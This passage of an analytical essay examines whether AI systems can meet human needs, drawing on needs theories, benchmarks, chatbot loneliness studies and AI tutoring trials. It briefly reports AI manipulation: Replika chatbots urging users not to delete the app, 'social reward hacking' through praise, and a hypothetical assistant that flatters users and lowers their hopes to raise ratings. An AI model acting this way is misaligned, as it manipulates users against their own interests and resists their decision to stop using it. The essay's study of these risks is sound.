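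### Needs and the means of meeting them

Even with a complete list of needs, people would still have to work out what to provide. Max-Neef distinguishes needs from satisfiers, the ways people meet them. He considers food and shelter satisfiers of the need for subsistence, and schooling and meditation satisfiers of the need for understanding. In his view, needs are the same everywhere, while satisfiers vary between cultures and change over time. He arranges the nine needs in a grid against four kinds of satisfier: personal qualities, institutions and tools, actions, and settings. Groups in different countries could fill in this grid very differently.

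One satisfier can meet several needs at once. A mother who breastfeeds her baby gives it nourishment, protection, affection and a sense of identity, while a more mechanical way of feeding may provide only the nourishment. Other satisfiers do damage. Max-Neef divides them into five types, illustrated here partly with his examples:

| Type | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyer | Fails to meet the need over time and harms others | An arms race meant to protect people |
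| Pseudo-satisfier | Gives a false sense that the need is met | Expensive clothes bought to gain an identity |
| Inhibiting | Meets one need in a way that blocks others | Parents who protect a child by deciding everything |
| Singular | Meets one need and leaves the others alone | A food parcel |
| Synergic | Meets several needs at once | Breastfeeding |

This distinction matters for surveys because many of Gallup's questions are about satisfiers. One is whether people can do what they do best at work, but a retired carpenter can use his skills without a job. If a question predicts well-being poorly in some region, people there may be meeting the need in a way the question doesn't cover.

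The same reasoning could protect any list from criticism, because whenever people seem to do well without something, a defender can say they must be meeting the need in some other way. To prevent this, researchers would have to write down in advance what could meet the need in a particular place, then look for people who have none of those things. If those people fared as well as their neighbours over several years, the need would not belong on the list.

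## What would it take for an AI system to serve a list of needs?

An AI system that served a list of needs would have to find out which needs a person hasn't met, help with them without taking over the person's decisions, and keep track of each need separately. Someone would also have to choose the list in a way that people in many cultures could accept. Researchers have worked on parts of this problem for several years, and there are now public tests of whether AI models support their users' well-being. But these tests mostly grade a model's answers to set questions or simulated users, so they can't show whether anyone ends up with more of their needs met.

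### Needs instead of clicks

Most AI products learn from people's choices. A video site recommends whatever keeps people watching, and companies train chatbots partly on which of two answers people prefer. This works well when people want what is good for them, but badly when they prefer flattery to the truth or would rather get a quick answer than understand the subject. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) uses these two cases to argue that preferences and well-being often diverge.

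Human and Watkins (2022) called for "needs-aware" AI instead. They define a need as something intrinsically necessary for a person, an organization or a society to do well or function well. Like Max-Neef, they separate needs from satisfiers. They also want developers to add tests of necessity and sufficiency to the regression methods common in machine learning. This is good advice, because regression only finds what is correlated with well-being. An assistant that relied on it might recommend things that don't meet a person's needs, such as a television for someone who is lonely.

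Human and Watkins offer no finished design, and they doubt that one definition of need will ever satisfy everybody. In *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, Watkins and Human (2022) also warn that the word "need" is powerful. Someone who says "I need coffee" has ruled out tea. Similarly, an AI system that decides what a patient needs has much more power than one that only lists treatment options.

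### A small world built on Maslow's hierarchy

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) uses a simulation to show how a product can hold people's attention for longer while serving them worse. A simulated person moves around a grid whose squares meet Maslow's five needs. The person always pursues the lowest unmet need and stays on a square until it has satisfied that need or a lower one becomes urgent. Satisfaction of every need fades with time. Squares vary in how attractive they are and how fast they satisfy the need.

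In the first version of the grid, the more attractive squares also satisfied needs faster. Lehman then added squares that were very attractive but satisfied the need for belonging slowly, to represent products such as social media feeds. The person spent more time on belonging and met fewer needs on average. In one typical log, the person repeatedly worked for 75 minutes, spent 280 minutes on social media and ate for 75 minutes. Social media took up 65 per cent of the time, and the person spent none on esteem or self-actualization.

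Such squares can arise without anyone designing them. When Lehman had a program redesign the grid to maximize the time people spent on its squares, time spent and needs met both rose at first. Then the program settled on many attractive, slow squares, and people met fewer needs. When it maximized needs met instead, time spent also rose because people wandered less, so heavy use is not in itself a sign of harm.

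The simulation probably exaggerates the damage, because it assumes Maslow's order. In the simulation, a person can't look for esteem until belonging is satisfied, so they get stuck on a slow square. Real people seem to benefit from meeting needs in almost any order, so they could leave the feed half satisfied and go to work on something they are good at, though they would still have lost the time. Lehman presents the hierarchy as a richer model of people than one that treats every choice as proof of what they want, without claiming that the hierarchy is true.

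### Relationships with AI

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, use the three needs of self-determination theory to ask what a long relationship with an AI system might do to a person:

- Competence: does the system help people develop, or do so much for them that they lose skills?
- Autonomy: are people's choices still their own if the system keeps shaping what they prefer?
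- Relatedness: does an AI companion ease loneliness, or make human company, with its conflicts and compromises, harder to bear?

One danger is "social reward hacking," in which an AI system uses social cues, such as praise, to get longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. For example, chatbots made by the company Replika have tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

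A person who has grown attached to an AI system may want different things than before and may also judge the system more kindly, so users' ratings are a poor test of whether the relationship is good for them. Kirk and colleagues therefore want researchers to study real users in ordinary life.

The three needs suggest useful questions, but they don't determine what an AI system should do in a given case. For example, someone who asks for a finished spreadsheet may not want to learn how to make one. Relatedness is also hard to judge from feelings alone, because a chatbot might make people feel loved but can't give them a bed for the night in an emergency.

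### What laboratories and benchmarks cover

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, asks the model to consider users' immediate wants, their deeper goals, the standards they take for granted, their right to make their own decisions, and their long-term flourishing. If a user says that their boss will fire them unless the code works, the model might notice the stress and consider whether to mention it. Relying on the model is acceptable if the person would endorse that on reflection. If someone relies on the model for emotional support, it should provide that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources.

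This is close to serving needs, but the document leaves the weighing to the model's judgement and does not work from a list of needs. It also describes how Askell and colleagues hope the model will behave, and they acknowledge that it may not always do so.

Benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models, check behaviour more directly. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Other AI models grade the open-ended answers, but more than three quarters of the questions have fixed answers, and many of those questions come from tests of subjects such as anatomy and philosophy. A model can therefore earn much of its score by recalling facts, whether or not it would detect that a user is lonely.

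The best of 36 models scored 83 to 84 out of 100 in June 2026 on a benchmark from the technology company Gloo, which sets the target at 90 (*Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report*, 2026). Scores can also change a lot for reasons that are hard to identify. For example, GPT-5.1 answered 83 per cent of the fixed-answer questions on character correctly in one round and 37 per cent about six months later.

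Two other benchmarks put models in more realistic situations. ImpactBench, led by MIT Media Lab and other research groups, tested ten models in 48,540 conversations with simulated adults and teenagers. The models showed helpful behaviour in 69 per cent of evaluations but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53 per cent. Their most common weakness was in supporting users' learning and agency. HumaneBench tested 15 models in 800 situations, such as a teenager worrying about their body. Two thirds of the models became harmful when told to disregard well-being, according to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*. A company that builds a product on such a model could undo much of its good behaviour with a simple instruction.

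### What the surveys imply for design

If meeting one need helps a person about as much whether or not their other needs are met, an assistant has no reason to wait until someone's income is secure before helping them with friendship. Some needs are still more urgent than others. Someone who will lose their home on Friday should deal with the rent first because the deadline is close and the harm would be severe, not because shelter comes before friendship in a hierarchy of needs.

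The surveys are also evidence against giving an assistant a single well-being score to raise. Going by the 123-country study, an assistant that tried to raise ladder scores would concentrate on money for food and shelter, while one that tried to make people's days more enjoyable would concentrate on respect and company. Neither would have much reason to mention safety problems, such as a broken lock on the front door.

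Combining several scores into one can hide a low score. To prevent this, Hilliard and colleagues multiply their seven scores and take the seventh root, but a model with 90 in six areas and 40 in the seventh would still get 80, compared with 83 for an ordinary average. It is safer to report each need separately and set a minimum for each.

National conditions limit what an assistant can do for one person. It can explain how to claim unemployment benefit only in a country that has one, and it can't build a clinic. Some help also loses its value when all the competitors for something receive it. If an assistant writes excellent applications for all 200 people who want the same ten jobs, still only ten of them will be hired. This illustrates why Human and Watkins argue for considering the needs of organizations and societies as well as individuals.

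### One problem, three assistants, two cultures

Suppose two people who lost their jobs two months ago and hardly see anyone each ask an assistant to improve their CV. Mikko lives alone in Helsinki, and his unemployment benefit covers food and rent. Dewi lives in Surabaya, Indonesia. She worked informally and gets no benefit, and she has been avoiding her relatives because she is ashamed of losing her job.

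The first assistant follows Maslow's order. The second tries to get the highest possible rating after each conversation. The third has an unranked checklist of needs. It does what the person asked, then asks whether they want help with anything else.

| Assistant | Mikko | Dewi |
|---|---|---|
| Maslow-ordered | Confirms that he has food, rent and safety, then turns to his loneliness | Works on money for food and rent, and leaves her isolation until later |
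| Satisfaction-maximizing | Praises his CV and keeps him company every evening | Praises her CV and agrees that she needn't tell her family yet |
| Unranked checklist | Improves his CV, then suggests a volunteer repair workshop where he could use his skills and meet people | Improves her CV, then offers to help her plan what to say to her sister, who may know of work |

The Maslow-ordered assistant serves Mikko fairly well because he has already met his lower needs. It serves Dewi badly because it puts off company until she has money, though her relatives may be her best route to both food and a job.

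Mikko and Dewi might both give the second assistant the highest rating. Mikko has pleasant evenings but still knows nobody who would help him in an emergency, and Dewi feels relieved while her debts grow. If the developer replaced the rating with a question about life satisfaction, the assistant could raise Dewi's score by persuading her to hope for less. Sen and Nussbaum worried about this kind of adaptation to hardship.

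The checklist assistant asks Mikko and Dewi about the same needs but suggests different ways to meet them. It has to learn what suits each of them from their answers, not from their nationalities, since many Finns have close families and many Indonesians live alone. If Dewi willingly follows her older brother's advice, the assistant shouldn't urge her to decide alone for the sake of autonomy.

This assistant has faults too. Going through a long list would feel like an interrogation, so it should probably ask one open question and stop if the answer is no. It would also need an exception for emergencies, such as a user who hasn't eaten for days. It can't create a vacancy in either city. The example only illustrates what each design would tend to do, and a trial would be needed to show which one leaves people better off.

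### Paternalism and guesswork

Mikko asked for a better CV, not an opinion on his social life. A system that acts on its own estimate of people's needs, whatever they say, treats them like children and undermines their autonomy, which is itself one of the needs on the list. Laukkonen and colleagues reply that users and communities should decide what a system aims for. Some people may want one that only follows instructions, while others may authorize it to hold them to their long-term goals, much as a client authorizes a lawyer.

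Consent answers much, but not all, of the objection. Many people never change default settings, so the developer will often be choosing for them. A system may also influence the consent of people who have grown attached to it. Offering two or three plans that balance needs differently would leave more of the decision to the user than a single recommendation would. Ignoring needs is not neutral either, because a product designed to prolong conversations already steers people.

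A system can also be wrong about what someone needs. In another of Lehman's experiments, a language model judged from logs of simulated people's activities whether they were flourishing. Some of them spent hours on social media because they had found a supportive community of artists there, and the model wrongly rated them lower. A second version used people's answers to questions about their experience, and could distinguish this group from people who felt addicted.

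Asking is the right remedy, but it is harder with real people than in the experiment, where language models played the people and described their feelings quite openly. A real user may be too embarrassed to mention hunger, or may not know what is wrong, like the child who lacks zinc. An assistant could guess better if it knew more about a person's money, health and friendships, but the person would have less privacy. So it seems better for the assistant to present a guess as a question and act on it only if the person agrees.

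### Optimizing the measure

The danger in Lehman's grid remains even if developers replace clicks with needs, because any measure of needs is also a stand-in for the needs themselves. If developers rewarded an assistant whenever users said they had someone to count on, it could succeed by persuading them to count on the assistant. Rewarding it for users' sense of competence could teach it to praise bad work.

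Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some measures out of training and using them only as checks. They can also look for evidence outside the conversation, such as whether Mikko has met a friend this month or Dewi has paid her rent. But improving one measure may worsen another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy, and notes that developers rarely publish results on responsible AI benchmarks for the most advanced models. Without those results, outsiders can't easily tell what a company gave up to improve a well-being score.

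### Who chooses the list?

The Flourishing AI Benchmark shows how much depends on who chooses the needs. Six of its seven dimensions come from Tyler VanderWeele's work at Harvard, which treats religious community as a path to flourishing rather than a main part of it. The benchmark adds faith as a seventh, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. Gloo also runs a version that judges answers from a Christian point of view. All 36 models scored lower on it, by 4 points for GPT-5 Mini and 19 for Claude Opus 4.5, and faith scores fell by 30 points on average. A Christian user might find the resulting ranking of models helpful, while a Hindu or an atheist might prefer the reverse. Hilliard and colleagues say they did not examine how well the dimensions apply in other cultures.

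A list of needs that leaves out faith still isn't neutral. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, objects that *Claude's Constitution* rests on the values of rich Western democracies, such as privacy, self-determination and individual well-being. Surveys partly answer this objection, because autonomy, in the sense of acting willingly, is associated with well-being in most countries tested. But this evidence can't justify giving autonomy the same weight everywhere or give a company the authority to decide for everyone.

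Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* that Anthropic base its undefined ethical terms on human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That would give the terms a source outside the company, one far more widely recognized than any company's own document. But human rights law mainly concerns what governments and companies owe people, so it provides little guidance on what an AI system should say to someone who has no friends.

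A more workable arrangement might combine a short common list with local choices. The list could contain the needs with broad support: food, shelter and health, safety, close relationships, and autonomy. Communities could add faith or other goods and decide which ways of meeting needs an assistant should suggest. But communities can be oppressive too. If Dewi's family wanted the assistant to push her into a marriage, she would have to be able to overrule them.

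## Does using AI help to meet these needs or get in the way?

AI can help meet these needs or get in the way, depending on the need and how people use it. Talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness for a while, but the heaviest users tend to end up lonelier and see less of other people. AI tutors have raised test scores in several trials, made little difference in others and been associated with lower grades in one. The trials below mostly concern social support and mastery, but few measured whether people had someone to count on or felt more capable.

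### A month of talking to ChatGPT

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a chat format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or not set).

By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. We can't tell whether using a chatbot caused either change, because every participant used one, and holidays or the season could have had the same effect.

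People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialized less and became more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for participants' earlier scores. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might feel lonelier and also turn to the chatbot more.

The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable, and they show very small differences. People who used either voice were less lonely than people who typed, by at most 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, or about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Even this comparison isn't purely random, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the assignment itself had changed. People used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot,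 than people who could talk about anything.

The trial is decent evidence that using one version of ChatGPT rather than another for a few minutes a day hardly affects loneliness. It can't show what happens to people who talk to a chatbot for hours. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished, and those who dropped out may have had different experiences.

### The heaviest users

An average can hide a small group with serious problems. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for such a group in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* by automatically checking over 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode hardly ever showed these signs, but a small number showed some of them in more than half of their conversations.

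In a three-month study, most heavy ChatGPT users did not become more emotional in their conversations, though a few did. OpenAI's records couldn't show whether the chatbot or something else in their lives caused the change. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, so a problem that affected only 1 per cent of them would affect more than 4 million people.

The later study *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. This could be because chatbots replace friends or because people turn to chatbots after losing friends.

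### Feeling heard and having someone to count on

Experiments with companion chatbots, designed to act as friends or partners, give more favourable results over short periods. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard.

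The same review describes a study in which texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. The comparison somewhat favored the human pairs, because they had met briefly first and the chatbot may not have retained earlier conversations. In another study, college students who used a wellness companion app for six weeks reported better well-being than students without it. That comparison is more useful than any the ChatGPT trial allowed, but six weeks is still short.

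People can also feel relief after each conversation without any lasting change. A man might feel better every evening after talking to an AI companion but be just as lonely the next morning. To distinguish temporary relief from lasting change, researchers would have to ask him how lonely he feels before he opens the app and again some weeks after he stops using it.

A companion chatbot could plausibly make people feel loved, but it can't do much to give them someone to count on in an emergency. These are Gallup's two signs of social support, and in the 123-country study, someone who feels loved by a chatbot but has no friends would still count as lacking social support.

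A questionnaire about relatedness might give the opposite result. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) describes this need as satisfied when people feel connected, cared for and socially significant, and a user could feel all of these with a chatbot. Whether AI meets the need for relationships therefore depends partly on whether researchers measure the feeling or the practical help. In the ChatGPT trial, the measure closest to practical help was a short questionnaire about contact with family and friends, and scores on it fell slightly.

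### Four tutoring trials

Researchers have tested AI tutors on a larger scale than AI companions. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in which teachers in Sierra Leone used the company's chatbot in half their maths lessons. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low studied pupils in Tennessee who were behind in maths and practised on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave some lecturers at the University of Maryland an AI assistant for their courses. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), Li, Bray and colleagues helped lecturers in the United States, Hong Kong and India design their own.

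| Trial | Who took part | Length | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms | 8 weeks | +0.26 on a maths test |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Pupils in 18 schools | Two school years | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a maths test |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 students, 30 lecturers | One semester | −0.29 on final grades (−0.37 where the same course was compared) |
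| Li and colleagues | 7,200 students in 55 classes | Three semesters | +0.32 on supervised exams |

The gain in Sierra Leone would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. But pupils who were already good at maths benefited most. Based on Google's reported estimates, a pupil one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45 standard deviations, while one equally far below average would gain only 0.06. If this pattern holds elsewhere, AI tutoring could improve average learning but do little for the pupils with the greatest need. The trial also can't isolate the chatbot's effect, because pupils worked in pairs on shared devices, in lessons that teachers had planned around the chatbot, while the comparison classes had ordinary lessons.

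In Tennessee, the gains were about the same as other research has found for Khan Academy without AI, probably because pupils hardly used the tutor. The typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

The result from Maryland is the hardest to believe. In a blog post, Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement*, points out that only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever opened the assistant. If it lowered grades only through use, the average user's grade would have had to fall by

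0.29 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations

An effect that large would put an average student in the bottom 3 per cent, which is very unlikely when many users opened the assistant only once. Perhaps the lecturers who had the assistant taught differently or happened to grade more strictly. With only 30 lecturers, a few unusual ones could change the result a lot. The trial is a reason for caution, but it's weak evidence that using an AI tutor harms learning.

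Li and colleagues provide the strongest evidence about university students. They compared each class with earlier years of the same class and counted only exams on which students could not use AI. They added the exam rule after registering their plans, but it makes the result easier to trust because AI help during an exam would raise scores without any learning.

### Why do the results differ so much?

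How people use an AI tutor seems to matter more than whether they have one. At a university in Chile, the economist Sebastian Gallegos found that giving students guidance on how to learn with an AI course assistant raised their final exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations, and he concluded that guidance mattered more than adoption. In Maryland, only two lecturers ended the semester with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer rather than give it.

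A tutor that pupils enjoy may also get more use. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a maths tutor that can speak to pupils through a cartoon of their own teacher. Half of 6,000 pupils in Arizona used it for at least two problems a week. Those pupils scored higher in maths, but they were not randomly assigned, so greater motivation may explain the difference.

When tutoring sessions do take place, AI tutors can compare well with human ones. *StudentBench* (2026) found that students preparing for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, made equivalent gains with AI and human tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 pupils at five British schools, found that they did at least as well with an AI tutor as with a human one, though an expert checked each of the AI tutor's messages before the pupil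 saw it.

### Scores are not the same as feeling capable

These scores don't measure mastery the way the needs surveys do, which is by asking people whether they learn things, use their abilities or feel effective. A pupil could get better marks but feel less capable because she compares herself with a machine that answers instantly. Praise from an AI could also make pupils feel clever when they haven't learned anything.

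*Interact More, Learn More*, a randomized trial of an AI tutor in a university marketing course, came closer to measuring felt competence because it measured self-efficacy, people's belief that they can do a task. It also measured interest and performance. The tutor made no significant difference to any of the three.

Li and colleagues asked students in the AI classes whether they had learned a lot, and the average answer was about 4 out of 5. They did not ask students in the other classes, so this can't show that AI made anyone feel more capable. About 16 times as many students said the AI tools had improved the course as said the tools had made it worse, but neither course ratings nor students' activity in the courses improved.

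Teachers' use of AI can also affect their students. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which teachers were given an AI assistant. Their students found classes less interesting, enjoyable and important. Students of weaker teachers also scored lower on their final exams, according to FutureEd's *From the Field*. If the trial had measured only the teachers, the time they saved might have looked like a success.

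### Does help make people less able on their own?

Help with a task can improve the result without improving the person's skill. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) tested this among 153 students learning to write mathematical proofs. A randomly chosen half got access to AI help earlier than the rest, and their homework scores were 2.56 points higher during that time. On the next midterm, which they took without AI, they scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment for an earlier exam. The exam difference could be due to chance (the plausible range is −5.60 to +0.66), so the study doesn't show that AI harmed their learning, but it makes a large benefit unlikely.

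Oreopoulos and Low summarize an earlier experiment with high-school pupils that found clearer harm. Pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that guided pupils instead of giving answers avoided the harm.

Unrestricted access doesn't always have this effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without an ordinary chatbot. Students with the chatbot scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without it, and the gain was still there a week later, but their essays hardly improved. A chatbot may be good at explaining facts to beginners but less useful, or even harmful, when people need to practice a skill.

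The students in these experiments were all learning a skill, so the results don't show whether an accountant or a nurse who relies on AI for years loses a skill she already has.

### Autonomy and respect

Relying on a chatbot doesn't necessarily reduce autonomy. In self-determination theory, a man who willingly lets a chatbot plan his week is acting autonomously. He is no longer acting autonomously if he wants to stop using it and can't, or if it has persuaded him to want things he would reject on reflection.

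Fang and colleagues measured the first of these problems fairly directly, by asking about compulsive use and distress at being separated from the chatbot. After a week, average scores were near the bottom of both scales. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were linked to more emotional dependence than free conversations were, which suggests that dependence isn't limited to AI companions. Fang and colleagues suggest that people who keep asking for advice may lose confidence in their own decisions, but they did not test this in their trial or ask participants Gallup's questions about autonomy.

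The trial offers only indirect evidence about respect. A language model used to grade the conversations classified about 14 per cent of the expressive voice's messages as ignoring users' boundaries, compared with 3 per cent of the text version's. Some of these may have been cases where the voice cut people off mid-sentence. The text version was more empathetic, but its users were slightly lonelier, so measuring the warmth of an AI's tone is not a good substitute for measuring how people fare.

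Flattery could distort survey results because Gallup's measure of respect includes pride. A chatbot that praises poor work might make someone proud of it without anyone respecting them more. To test this, researchers would have to vary the praise while keeping the quality of help the same, which none of the trials above did.

### Food, shelter and safety

These trials also provide no direct evidence about material needs or safety. Better maths skills might help pupils in Sierra Leone earn more as adults, but an eight-week trial can't show whether they will.

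A trial of AI farming advice should measure how much a family harvests and whether they go hungry before the next harvest. A chatbot may correctly identify a disease in a farmer's maize, and the farmer may rate it highly, but the family will eat no better if they can't afford the treatment. A trial that uses AI to decide who gets aid should measure whether more hungry people receive it, and a trial of AI medical advice should measure whether patients recover. Each trial could include a group that gets the cost of the AI service in cash, since cash is already known to raise well-being in poor countries.

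### What should a trial in several countries measure?

Most of the trials above took place in the United States, and the evidence on chatbots and loneliness is even less international. Phang and colleagues analysed only English conversations, and Fang and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to people who live outside the United States or don't speak English. A chatbot might replace much more human company for someone in a large household than for someone who lives alone.

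A better trial would give some people access to an AI system and others none, in both rich and poor countries, and ask everyone the same questions about all six needs. It would also include at least one measure that doesn't depend on how the person feels about the system.

| Need | What these AI trials measured | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Basic needs | Nothing | Meals missed, rent paid |
| Safety | Nothing | Assaults and thefts, and places people avoid |
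| Social support | Loneliness, contact with others | Whether a friend or relative would help in an emergency |
| Respect | Tone of the chatbot's messages | Treatment by other people, with a companion's report |
| Mastery | Test scores, grades, self-efficacy | Felt competence, and skill without AI |
| Autonomy | Compulsive use, emotional dependence | Freedom to choose, and whether people can stop using the system |

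The questions should specify whether they are about people or chatbots. Otherwise, two users of AI companions with the same lives could give different answers about love or respect because only one of them counted the chatbot.

The trial should also measure life evaluation and the previous day's feelings separately, because AI could improve one without the other. For example, someone might enjoy an evening with an AI companion but judge their life as a whole no differently.

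Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, researchers need roughly

people per group = 16 / (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would require about 1,600 people per group in each country, and detecting an effect of 0.05 would require 6,400. To detect a difference of the same size between the effects in two countries, researchers would need twice as many people per group in each country. Asking everyone the same questions before the trial would reduce these numbers. If whole classes or villages received the AI system together, the trial would need more people, because people in the same place tend to give similar answers.

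Finally, the researchers should take the system away from some users after six months or a year and keep interviewing them. If it helped people make friends or learn a trade, they should still benefit after losing access. If it only relieved a feeling, the benefit should fade soon.
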